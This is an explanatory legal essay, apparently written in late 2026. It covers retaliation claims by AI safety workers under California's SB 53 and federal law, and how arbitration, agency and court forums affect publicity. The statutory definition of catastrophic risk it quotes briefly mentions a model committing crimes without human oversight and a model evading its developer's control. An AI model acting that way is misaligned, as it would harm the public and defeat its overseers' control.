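# Arbitration, agency hearings and jury trials: how the forum decides whether retaliation over AI safety becomes public

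## What an AI safety retaliation claim is and who can hear it

A retaliation claim is a legal claim that an employer punished a worker for a report or refusal that the law protects. In the AI industry, such a claim might come from someone who tests or builds models, concludes that one of them is dangerous, tells a manager or an official, and then loses their job. In the United States, the forum, meaning the body that hears the claim, can be a private arbitrator, a government agency, or a court, where a jury may decide the facts.

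An arbitrator should apply the same whistleblower law as a judge, but the forums differ in what they cost, how far the loser can appeal, and how much outsiders can read about the case. In AI safety cases, that last difference matters to people beyond the two parties because the evidence may concern a model that millions of people use.

### What the worker has to prove

In a hypothetical case, a researcher at a California AI company tests a model before release and finds that it gives good answers to questions about growing a dangerous virus. She emails her manager that the company should hold the release. Three weeks later the company fires her, citing poor performance.

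To win a retaliation claim, a worker must show that she made a protected disclosure, that the company knew about it and took an adverse action against her, and that the disclosure helped to cause that action. A disclosure is protected if its content, its recipient and the person who made it all fall within a whistleblower law.

Knowledge and adverse action are easy to prove here, since she wrote to her own manager and lost her job, but they can be harder to prove in other cases. The law-firm guide *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law* lists some less obvious punishments that can count as adverse action, such as exclusion from meetings or a bad review that is inconsistent with the worker's record. California law also covers a worker whom the employer wrongly suspects of having reported something. A worker who reported anonymously must prove that the company worked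 out, or at least guessed, who she was.

Causation is usually the difficult part, because few employers admit to retaliating. California's rule on causation comes from the case of Wallen Lawson, who stocked PPG paint in hardware stores. He complained that his supervisor had ordered him to mix colors wrongly so that the retailer would have to sell them at a discount. PPG later fired him and cited his performance. A federal trial judge applied an older test, borrowed from discrimination law, that required Lawson to show that this reason was a pretext, and rejected his claim because he could not.

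In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), Justice Kruger wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the older test does not govern whistleblower claims. The worker must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the report was a "contributing factor" in the employer's decision. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have made the same decision anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

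So the researcher loses if the company proves that her poor reviews alone would have led it to fire her, but not merely because the reviews were poor. If the company proves this, she recovers nothing, not even her lawyer's fees. Timing helps her because, according to *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, California has since January 2024 presumed retaliation when the adverse action comes within 90 days of the protected activity, and the employer must rebut that presumption.

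The federal "contributing factor" test has the same two steps. It appears in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX), which protects workers who report certain frauds and securities violations connected with public companies. About a dozen other federal whistleblower laws use the same standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024). In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a SOX whistleblower does not have to prove retaliatory intent. An appeals court had thrown out a jury verdict for the employee because the trial judge had not required such proof. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and sent the case back.

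California's test is stricter on its face, though it may be closer to the federal test than it sounds. Kruger wrote that liability does require proof of retaliatory intent, but also accepted that a worker can win when legitimate reasons contributed to the decision. Morrison Foerster read the federal ruling as keeping intent as an element without requiring the worker to prove animus. If the researcher can show that her manager fired her partly because of the safety email, she probably has a case under either test.

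### Which warnings the law protects

None of this helps a worker whose report was not a protected disclosure, and an AI safety warning can easily fail at that point.

California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees in every industry, but only for reports about breaches of law. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, but she does not have to be right. She can report to a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, she is protected even if reporting is part of her job. Without that provision, a company could argue that a safety researcher who reports a danger is only doing her ordinary work.

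Before SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, there was little AI safety law to violate. The act applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis from January 2026, concludes that section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of these duties. If the researcher writes in her email that the company promised in its framework to get outside testing before release, and that nobody did the testing, she is reporting a suspected violation of state law.

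Her actual email made no such point. She wrote that the model was dangerous. For that kind of warning SB 53 added Labor Code section 1107.1, which protects reports that a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken the law. The definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces in full, is narrow. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

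- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A virus that could kill thousands meets the threshold, but many serious dangers do not. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths falls short, and that a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents may also fall short. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out is outside the definition, however large the attack is.

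Section 1107.1 also protects only a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a loss of control, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to injury or property loss. Nobody yet knows how broadly the definition of "covered employee" applies. LawAI describes a broad reading that includes anyone responsible for information security, and a narrow one that includes only the part of a safety team that works on catastrophic risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had reduced who was eligible. The invented researcher, who tests models for dangerous capabilities, very likely qualifies, but an engineer on the product team who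 noticed the same answers might not.

Neither section covers independent contractors, although a court may find that a person with a contractor's title is legally an employee. This is a large omission because AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

Protection also depends on who receives the report. Section 1107.1 covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not expressly protect telling a journalist or posting online, even when the danger is imminent.

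Neither statute may therefore protect a warning about a lawful but dangerous act. Section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation, and very little AI law forbids a dangerous release. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, observes that nothing sets a substantive safety standard for a frontier model to meet before release. Section 1107.1 does not require a violation, but the warning must concern a catastrophe of the size and type the statute covers, and the employee must have the duties it specifies. If the researcher had warned that the model was encouraging vulnerable users to harm themselves, she might have no retaliation claim under either section unless she could tie the warning to a specific law or to a commitment in the company's framework. Her claim may then depend largely on how the company drafted the framework, since a vague one contains fewer commitments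 it could violate.

A lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, may test the edge of this gap. Kim sued in California state court in June 2026, alleging that xAI had fired him for pressing for safeguards on its chatbot Grok. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that he had complained that neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". That wording turns a safety warning into a prediction of lawbreaking, which suits a claim under a statute like section 1102.5. Kim may have had little choice but to rely on such a statute, because he dates his firing to September 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It is open to argument whether predicting violations counts as disclosing a violation.

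### What a successful claim is worth

A worker who wins under section 1102.5 can get their job back, lost pay, damages for emotional distress, attorney's fees and, if the employer acted with malice, oppression or fraud, punitive damages. The employer may also owe the worker a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, according to *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*.

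Section 1107.1, in the codified text on FindLaw, provides for attorney's fees and uses the same burden-shifting rule as *Lawson*. It also lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order, for example to stop a dismissal. The employee must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the judge must weigh the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. The section does not mention damages, but Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advises employers that covered employees can sue for them.

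SB 53 sets no new penalty for retaliation. LawAI believes the existing $10,000 maximum applies and calls it meagre compared with the $1 million maximum for a large developer that breaks SB 53's transparency rules. LawAI is right that $10,000 will not deter a company with revenue above $500 million, but a damages award or the prospect of a public trial might.

### Protection outside California

The same email could have a different legal status in another state. New York's general whistleblower law extends to contractors and to dangers to public health and safety, including serious harm to a single person, according to LawAI. Connecticut's ban on retaliation, which follows the California model, took effect on October 1, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini. Illinois has a similar ban that starts in January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*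 (2026), the attorney general enforces the act and individuals have no right to sue under it. A fired researcher in Chicago would apparently have to rely on the attorney general or some other statute.

No federal statute deals specifically with AI safety reports. SOX might cover a researcher who says that a public company lied to its shareholders about a model's safety, but it would not cover one who says only that the model is dangerous. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would close much of this gap by protecting employees and contractors who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths. The act was still a bill in July 2026, when AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposed extending it to public disclosures where other channels have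 failed.

### The three forums

A California employee can take a section 1102.5 claim straight to court within three years, complain to the state Labor Commissioner within one year, or do both. A SOX claim has to start at the US Department of Labor. A contract signed on joining the company may require the worker to arbitrate the California claim, but federal law does not let it require arbitration of a SOX retaliation claim. The table gives the usual position in each forum.

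| | Arbitration | Agency | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A private arbitrator, often a retired judge or a lawyer | An investigator; in federal cases, then an administrative law judge (an agency official who holds hearings and issues written decisions) | A judge, with a jury for disputed facts |
| Who pays | The employer usually pays most of the arbitrator's fee | Taxpayers fund the agency; each side pays its own lawyer | Taxpayers fund the court; each side pays its own lawyer, but a winning employee can often recover fees |
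| Jury | No | No | Yes, in most claims for damages |
| Appeal | Very little: a court can set aside an award only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or bias | In federal cases, to a review board and then an appeals court | To a higher court, mainly on errors of law |
| What a stranger can read | Usually no documents, unless a party files the award in court | Usually the written decision after a federal hearing, but little of the investigation | The complaint, most motions, trial evidence and the verdict, except what a judge seals |

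"Public" can mean that outsiders learn only that a dispute exists, that they also learn what the worker alleges, or that they also learn what a decision-maker found after hearing both sides. A lawsuit usually reveals the dispute and the allegations on the day the worker files it. Kim's case was at that stage in June 2026, when anyone could read his account of xAI but no judge or jury had tested it. If such a case settles, the allegations stay on the record without any finding on them. In arbitration, a worker can win after a full hearing without any outsider learning that there was a dispute.

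The public may learn little about the model even from a public finding. The legal question is why the company fired the worker, and she needs only reasonable cause for her belief about the danger. A jury could decide for the hypothetical researcher without deciding whether the model would have helped anyone grow a virus. To find that out, an outsider would need her test results and the company's internal emails, which might not become trial exhibits.

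## How contracts and statutes choose the forum

A fired employee may have given up the right to a jury trial before the first day of work. Many employers require workers to sign a predispute arbitration agreement, a contract made before any dispute exists that sends later claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. If the hypothetical researcher signed one, federal law will usually require her to arbitrate, even if her claim arises under a California statute. Her best way to avoid arbitration is a federal statute that exempts her type of claim.

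### Why California cannot keep its own claims in court

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes a written agreement to arbitrate "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", except on grounds that would undo any contract, such as fraud or duress. The Act exempts the employment contracts of seamen, railroad workers and "any other class of workers engaged in foreign or interstate commerce". In *Circuit City Stores v. Adams* (2001), the Supreme Court limited that last phrase to transportation workers, though it could have been read to cover nearly everyone with a job. The Court had already held in *Gilmer v. Interstate/Johnson Lane* (1991) that an employee who agrees to arbitrate a statutory claim keeps the statutory right and changes only the forum.

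The Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that conflict with it. California tried to work around this in 2019 with AB 51, which made it a misdemeanor for an employer to require workers, as a condition of a job, to give up the right to take claims under the state's labor and discrimination laws to court. The drafters knew that a state cannot void arbitration agreements, so they left signed ones in force. An employer could therefore commit a crime by obtaining an agreement that a court would enforce.

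In *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2-1 that the Federal Arbitration Act preempts AB 51. The majority reasoned that a state obstructs the act if it refuses to enforce arbitration agreements, and also if it punishes employers for making them. The same three judges had upheld most of AB 51 in 2021, but one changed his vote. After *Bonta*, if SB 53 had promised every AI whistleblower a jury trial, that promise would very probably have been unenforceable against an employer with a signed arbitration agreement.

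Arbitration agreements are still subject to general contract law. California courts refuse to enforce an employment arbitration agreement that is unconscionable, meaning unfairly imposed and unfairly one-sided. Since *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), they have required, among other things, that the employer pay the costs unique to arbitration and that the arbitrator give written reasons. An employer with competent lawyers can meet these conditions, so they rule out badly drafted agreements but don't prevent employers from requiring arbitration.

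### The exceptions Congress has made

Congress can make exceptions to the Federal Arbitration Act, and in 2010 it made one for SOX whistleblower claims. The Dodd-Frank financial reform act added 18 U.S.C. § 1514A(e), under which no agreement or condition of employment can waive SOX whistleblower rights and remedies, "including by a predispute arbitration agreement". The subsection also makes a predispute arbitration agreement invalid and unenforceable "if the agreement requires arbitration of a dispute arising under this section".

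Read literally, the second part would void an entire arbitration agreement if it did not exclude SOX claims. In *Santoro v. Accenture Federal Services* (2014), an employee with no whistleblower claim relied on that reading to keep his age discrimination case in court. The Fourth Circuit rejected it and sent the case to arbitration. Dodd-Frank created a separate retaliation claim for people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission but did not attach the same bar to it, so the Third Circuit sent a Dodd-Frank claim to arbitration in *Khazin v. TD Ameritrade* (2014). A whistleblower who is fired can therefore have two federal claims but a right to take only one of them to a judge.

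The second major exception is the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act of 2022, which lets a person alleging assault or harassment choose court despite an earlier agreement to arbitrate. It is broader than the SOX rule in two respects. It covers a "case" that relates to the harassment dispute, and some courts, beginning with a New York federal court in *Johnson v. Everyrealm* (2023), have read "case" to include the worker's other claims, so those stay in court too. It also requires a judge to decide whether the act applies. An AI researcher with a plausible harassment claim might therefore get a public trial of her safety retaliation claim as well, while a colleague who suffered only the retaliation would not.

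### What OpenAI's applicants agree to

A candidate accepts OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement* by submitting a job application. The agreement is undated, and people who joined earlier may have signed different terms. It applies throughout hiring, employment and dismissal, and covers claims brought by either the company or the worker, including those about whistleblowing, retaliation, and health and safety. A single arbitrator hears each claim, and the worker cannot join a class action.

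The agreement has a delegation clause, which lets the arbitrator, not a judge, decide whether the arbitration agreement is valid and covers the claim. Under *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010), a court will enforce such a clause unless the worker challenges the clause itself. The arbitrator decides any argument that the whole contract is unfair. A court still decides whether the parties made a contract at all. That might matter here, because the applicant's signature isn't on the document, and the applicant may only have ticked a box on another screen.

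OpenAI also extends the delegation clause to future agreements between the parties, unless a later written amendment expressly restricts it. This looks like a response to *Coinbase v. Suski* (2024), where the Supreme Court held that when two contracts conflict over who decides whether a dispute goes to arbitration, a judge must decide which contract governs.

Six groups of claims fall outside the agreement:

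- workers' compensation, state disability and unemployment benefits, although retaliation for seeking those benefits stays inside;
- benefits under plans that the main federal pensions and benefits law governs;
- claims that SOX keeps out of predispute arbitration;
- claims against contractors that defense appropriations law keeps out of it;
- disputes that a federal statute "expressly states cannot be arbitrated" or made subject to a predispute agreement;
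- sexual assault and harassment disputes under the 2022 act, if the worker so chooses.

If a worker combines covered and excluded claims, the covered ones still go to arbitration "to the maximum extent permitted under applicable law". The Supreme Court allowed such a split in *Dean Witter Reynolds v. Byrd* (1985), although two forums then hear evidence about the same events.

It is not entirely clear whether a court or an arbitrator decides if a claim is excluded from arbitration. OpenAI leaves disputes about the 2022 harassment act, the class action waiver, and its rules for claims on behalf of the state to a court. It does not list SOX disputes, and SOX does not specify who decides them. If a researcher pleads a SOX claim and the company replies that it is really a safety complaint, the company can argue that the arbitrator should settle the matter. A judge seems unlikely to agree if the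 claim is plainly a SOX claim, but a borderline case could be delayed by months.

The agreement allows a worker to report to or file a charge with any government agency, and to talk about a retaliation claim. Permission to talk about the claim does not obviously extend to confidential test results that would support it.

### Where a claim under SB 53 goes

None of the exclusions covers a state whistleblower claim. The clause about statutes that forbid arbitration applies only to federal statutes, and SB 53 is a California law. If OpenAI dismissed the researcher for her email about the virus, an arbitrator would hear her claim under section 1107.1, the SB 53 provision that protects certain warnings of catastrophe. An arbitrator would also hear a claim under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, if she had reported a breach of the company's published safety framework.

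She would have difficulty avoiding arbitration. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing a catastrophic danger, but an arbitration agreement leaves her free to disclose it and affects only where she goes if the company punishes her for doing so. A court that favored a wider reading of the statute would still have to address *Bonta*. Arguing that the agreement is unconscionable would be no easier, because the delegation clause sends that argument to the arbitrator, and the terms on fees, evidence and written reasons appear to have been drafted to satisfy *Armendariz*.

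She has a better chance of getting into court to seek a temporary order under section 1107.1, which could put her dismissal on hold. OpenAI's agreement allows either side to seek such an order during arbitration, but mainly on the ground that the eventual award "may be rendered ineffectual without such relief". The statutory test, reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, is easier to meet. The company would argue that she had agreed to the narrower test, and she would reply that a private contract cannot rewrite the statute. Under either test, she would file papers describing the dispute in a public court, and the judge would have to form a provisional view of the merits.

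State officials offer another route because they never signed the arbitration agreement. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an employee's promise to arbitrate does not stop an agency from suing the employer in its own name. That reasoning should also protect a suit by California's Labor Commissioner. An arbitration agreement is more likely to block a hearing before the commissioner between the researcher and the company. In *Preston v. Ferrer* (2008), the Court held that an arbitration agreement displaced a proceeding before the same commissioner. OpenAI expressly permits federal agencies to adjudicate claims and award remedies, but makes no such promise about state agencies.

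California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers sue for penalties on the state's behalf, may also keep part of a case in court. Under the agreement, the worker's own part goes to arbitration, and the trial court pauses any part brought for other employees until the arbitrator decides whether the worker suffered a violation. The complaint would be public during that time, although a single retaliatory firing doesn't easily support a suit about other people's treatment.

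These are only parts of a case, and the arbitrator decides the claim for damages after a full hearing on why the company fired the employee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. If she had accepted these arbitration terms and brought a California retaliation claim, an arbitrator would decide which account was true.

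### What other AI companies require

Outsiders can read OpenAI's terms, which is unusual. Information about the other large American developers' terms is incomplete, and some of what follows is old.

Google has gone furthest in letting employees sue in open court. In February 2019, three months after thousands of employees walked out over its handling of sexual harassment, it announced that it would stop requiring employees to arbitrate any dispute with the company. The change did not bind the staffing firms that employ many of the people working in Google's offices. If the policy still stands, a Google researcher can take a claim under section 1107.1 directly to a California court.

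Microsoft and Meta made narrower changes. Microsoft stopped requiring arbitration of sexual harassment claims in December 2017, and said that only a limited number of its employees had been subject to the requirement. Meta, then called Facebook, did the same in November 2018. Neither announcement covered retaliation over safety concerns. It is unclear what arbitration terms either company now requires newly hired AI researchers to accept.

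The terms at Anthropic and xAI are unclear as well. Devin Kim, an engineer who says xAI fired him for pressing for safeguards on Grok, sued in a California state court in June 2026, but that does not prove he was free to do so, because an employer can respond to a lawsuit by asking the judge to send it to arbitration. Since *Morgan v. Sundance* (2022), an employer that litigates for too long before asking can lose the right to arbitrate, even if the delay did the worker no harm. By the time the employer asks for arbitration, the complaint is already public. This gives a worker a reason to file in court first and argue about the forum afterwards, though an angry judge or a contract that penalizes the tactic could make it expensive.

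### One firing under three sets of rules

Suppose the researcher's employer uses OpenAI's terms. The table shows her possible claims at a private lab, at a company listed on a stock exchange, and at either if Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as introduced.

| | California claims (sections 1102.5 and 1107.1) | Federal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Private lab, current law | Arbitrator | Usually none |
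| Listed company, current law | Arbitrator | SOX, if she reported that investors were misled: Labor Department, then possibly a federal court |
| Either, under the proposed act | Arbitrator | Labor Department, then possibly a federal court with a jury |

At the private lab, an employee's email saying that the model could help someone grow a virus supports a claim under section 1107.1, which goes to the arbitrator. SOX usually doesn't cover employees of private labs, because it applies mainly to companies with publicly traded securities. In 2014 the Supreme Court extended it to employees of those companies' private contractors, but a lab that only sells a model to a bank is probably too remote from the bank's disclosures to shareholders for the lab's employees to be covered.

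Moving her to a listed company changes nothing unless her email also raises something that SOX covers. Suppose she adds that the annual report tells investors that outside experts test every model before release, and that nobody tested this one. She may now have a SOX claim, which she must file with the Labor Department within 180 days. If the department has not issued a final decision 180 days after she files, she can use her kick-out right, the right to take a claim from an agency to federal court when the agency misses its deadline. That gives her a chance of a public trial, which her warning about the virus alone could not give her. Her California claims still go to the arbitrator.

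She would not need the sentence about shareholders under the proposed act, a U.S. Senate bill that covers a failure to respond appropriately to a serious danger. The bill would also protect reports of AI-related breaches of federal law and of security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model. As under SOX, a worker would first complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to federal court if the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days. A worker who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal costs.

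The bill's drafting could still hurt her case in two ways. She sent her email before the company had decided what to do about the danger, so its lawyers could say that she reported a danger and not yet a "failure to appropriately respond" to one. She could also miss the deadline. The bill allows up to six years for a court action, but she must first complain to the Labor Department, and for such complaints the bill uses the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law that gives workers only 90 days to file. Someone who read only the six-year limit could lose the claim after three months.

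### When an arbitrator's findings follow the worker into court

The case of Karl Hansen, who worked in security at Tesla's Nevada factory, suggests that a worker with one claim in each forum does not get two chances to win.

Hansen said that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had retaliated against him for reporting misconduct to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A federal judge kept his SOX claim in court and sent the others to arbitration. The arbitrator ruled against him, and the judge confirmed the award, which turned it into a court judgment. The judge then dismissed the SOX claim because the arbitrator had already decided facts on which it depended. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Hansen v. Musk* (2024), ruling that a confirmed award can settle issues on which a SOX claim depends, even though SOX bars arbitration of the claim itself.

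The outcome in *Hansen* was not obvious. In *McDonald v. City of West Branch* (1984), the Supreme Court had refused to let an arbitrator's decision in a union grievance defeat a federal civil rights suit, partly because Congress had meant judges to protect those rights. One could say the same of SOX after 2010, when Congress banned predispute agreements to arbitrate these claims. Under *Hansen*, an employer can still get much of what the ban denies it if the worker also has a claim that the ban does not cover.

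Issue preclusion stops a party from reopening a question that it has already fought over and lost. It applies only if the question is the same and the first decision depended on the answer. An arbitrator's finding that the researcher's email played no part in her dismissal would probably end her SOX claim. So would a finding, by clear and convincing evidence, that the company would have fired her anyway, because California law and SOX put the same burden on the employer. A ruling that her duties did not make her a "covered employee" under section 1107.1 should not hurt her SOX claim, because SOX has no such requirement.

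Under OpenAI's arbitration terms, an award has no preclusive effect in a dispute between the company and "any other employee". If the company fires a colleague for giving the same warning, he therefore cannot rely on the researcher's win, and the company cannot use her loss against him. The provision does not limit the award's preclusive effect on the researcher herself.

Her lawyer would have to plan the order of her claims carefully. She has 180 days to bring a SOX complaint but three years for a claim under section 1102.5, and the agreement lets her demand arbitration at any time before the ordinary deadline expires. She could bring the SOX claim first and either hold back the California claims or drop them. Holding them back would delay any money they might bring, and dropping them would give up punitive damages, which SOX does not offer.

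*Hansen* has a side effect that can make arbitration awards public. An employer that wants to use an award against a claim still pending in court needs a court to confirm it, which normally means filing the award. If the employer keeps the award private, it may be of little use against that claim.

### How the proposed act's wording differs from that of SOX

Sayidali and colleagues credit the current federal proposals with "barring the pre-dispute arbitration clauses companies use to keep disputes out of view". That is probably right for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but the Act's text is less direct than the SOX provision.

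The section's opening words in the U.S. Senate text are close to those of SOX. Its rights and remedies "may not be waived or altered" by a contract, a workplace policy or a condition of the job. "Altered" is a useful addition because a company could otherwise argue that arbitration changes a right without waiving it. The Senate text also extends the ban to any agreement that requires arbitration, mediation or a similar process "prior to seeking relief" from the Labor Department or a court. It has no counterpart to the flat SOX statement that no predispute agreement is valid or enforceable for these disputes.

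A lab could argue that, because of the words "prior to", the clause forbids arbitration only as a first step on the way to court and does not forbid an agreement under which arbitration replaces court. It could cite *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), in which the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration agreement despite a consumer law that voided waivers and referred to a "right to sue". The Court wanted a clearer command from Congress before it would set aside the Federal Arbitration Act.

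The worker has the stronger argument. The bill mentions arbitration by name, gives either party to a court action a right to a jury, and forbids any contract to alter the rights it creates. It would also be strange to ban arbitration that delays a lawsuit while allowing arbitration that prevents one. But under OpenAI's agreement, an arbitrator might hear this argument before a judge does. The agreement excludes disputes that a federal statute "expressly states" cannot be arbitrated, and its delegation clause lets the arbitrator interpret that exclusion. Two more sentences in the bill would fix this by copying the second part of the SOX provision and the 2022 harassment act's rule that a court decides such questions.

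The bill restricts arbitration agreements more broadly than SOX does, which could help or hurt workers. SOX restricts only agreements made before the dispute. The bill's ban has no such limit, so it might also void an agreement that a worker makes afterwards, with a lawyer's advice, because she wants a quick decision and no publicity.

### Where the federal bills stand in December 2026

None of the proposals described here had become law by the start of December 2026. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses and must be reintroduced in the next Congress.

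Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health, education and labor committee. Its best chance has been the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On June 24, 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026), Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons submitted amendment 6115 to the Senate's version, and it was "ordered to lie on the table", which means the Senate could vote on it later but had not yet done so. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections nearly identical to the original bill's. They also praise the amendment for extending those protections to contractors, but S. 1792 as introduced already covers contractors.

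Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House passed its version of the defense bill by 216 to 212 on July 22, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war in Iran. House leaders also arranged to attach a disputed voter-identification measure. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the bill passed by the full House with a Senate bill that had still cleared only committee. The contents were not yet fixed in November, when members of Congress were pushing to add chip export controls to the year-end bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Negotiators could still add the whistleblower amendment, but if they leave it out, it lapses with this year's bill.

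The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act has not been introduced, so it has no legal force and cannot formally lapse. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft contains whistleblower protections, but it would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If that preemption covered SB 53's duties on safety frameworks, a researcher would have fewer state-law violations to accuse her employer of, which would narrow her claim under section 1102.5.

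In July the draft's sponsors and others introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the bill as a plan for audits and transparency reports by frontier developers. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925 and lists incident reporting among its requirements. Trahan has since revised the bill, and two rival proposals appeared in early December, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act.

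*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. A law of this kind could help whistleblowers even if it didn't mention retaliation. Section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations, so each new federal safety duty would turn some warnings about danger into reports of lawbreaking. But the law would not by itself move the resulting claims out of arbitration.

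Newsroom America, citing a Library of Congress listing, reported that a separate Senate bill on whistleblowers who work for contractors was on the House floor schedule for November 30.

Only one of these measures would clearly put the researcher's SB 53 claim before a jury. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Restoring Justice for Workers Act* (2026), which Representative Jerrold Nadler, a Democrat, introduced in July, would make predispute agreements to arbitrate work disputes unenforceable for both state and federal claims. Because it would be a federal statute, it would avoid the obstacle that defeated AB 51. It would cover independent contractors, and a judge would decide whether it applied, even if the contract delegated that question to an arbitrator. It would also apply to agreements signed before it took effect, as long as the dispute arose afterward.

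Workers could still choose arbitration once a dispute existed. The employer could not require it, and would have to explain in plain language that the worker was free to refuse. The worker would then have at least 45 days before agreeing in writing, and the deadline for suing would be paused during that time. Arbitration clauses in union contracts would remain valid, but they could not take away a worker's right to enforce a statute in court.

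Nadler's bill will almost certainly lapse in January, and it will need a new sponsor because he did not run for re-election. The next Congress may be more receptive to it, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. But Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' Senate majority at 56 to 44, four votes short of the 60 that most bills need there, and a Republican president could veto the bill if it passed.

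## What happens in arbitration and what leaves the room

Unless Congress changes the law, a researcher who accepted OpenAI's terms will have to take her California retaliation claim to a single arbitrator. The arbitrator can give her any remedy she could have won individually in court. OpenAI pays the arbitrator, and she pays no more than it would cost to file a lawsuit. Since no court keeps a public file of the case, an outsider will learn of it only if one side talks or goes to court, or if an arbitration company lists it in data California requires it to publish.

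### The demand and the cooling-off period

Under OpenAI's terms, the researcher must begin by sending a written demand to the company's San Francisco office and to a company email address. It must state her claims, the facts behind them and the remedy she wants. The demand goes only to the company, whereas a lawsuit would start with a similar document that anyone could read in the court's file.

If she sues first and a judge sends her to arbitration, she has not necessarily missed her contract's deadline for demanding it. Under California's arbitration statute, *Title 9. Arbitration* (California Legislature, 2025), a timely lawsuit pauses that deadline until 30 days after the court makes a final ruling that she must arbitrate or 30 days after the lawsuit ends, whichever comes first.

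The demand starts a 30-day "Cooling Off Period". Either side can insist on a settlement meeting by phone or video. The researcher and a company representative must both attend, and each may bring a lawyer. If there is a meeting, the arbitrator isn't chosen until 30 days after it. If the researcher skips these steps, a court can halt the arbitration.

Claims that settle at this stage are probably the hardest for outsiders to detect. Nobody has chosen an arbitrator yet, so arbitration companies may have no record of the dispute.

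If the claim doesn't settle, the two sides try to agree on an arbitrator, who must be a retired judge or an experienced employment lawyer. If they can't agree, the case goes to JAMS, a private company that supplies arbitrators and administers their cases.

### Proving a motive with three depositions

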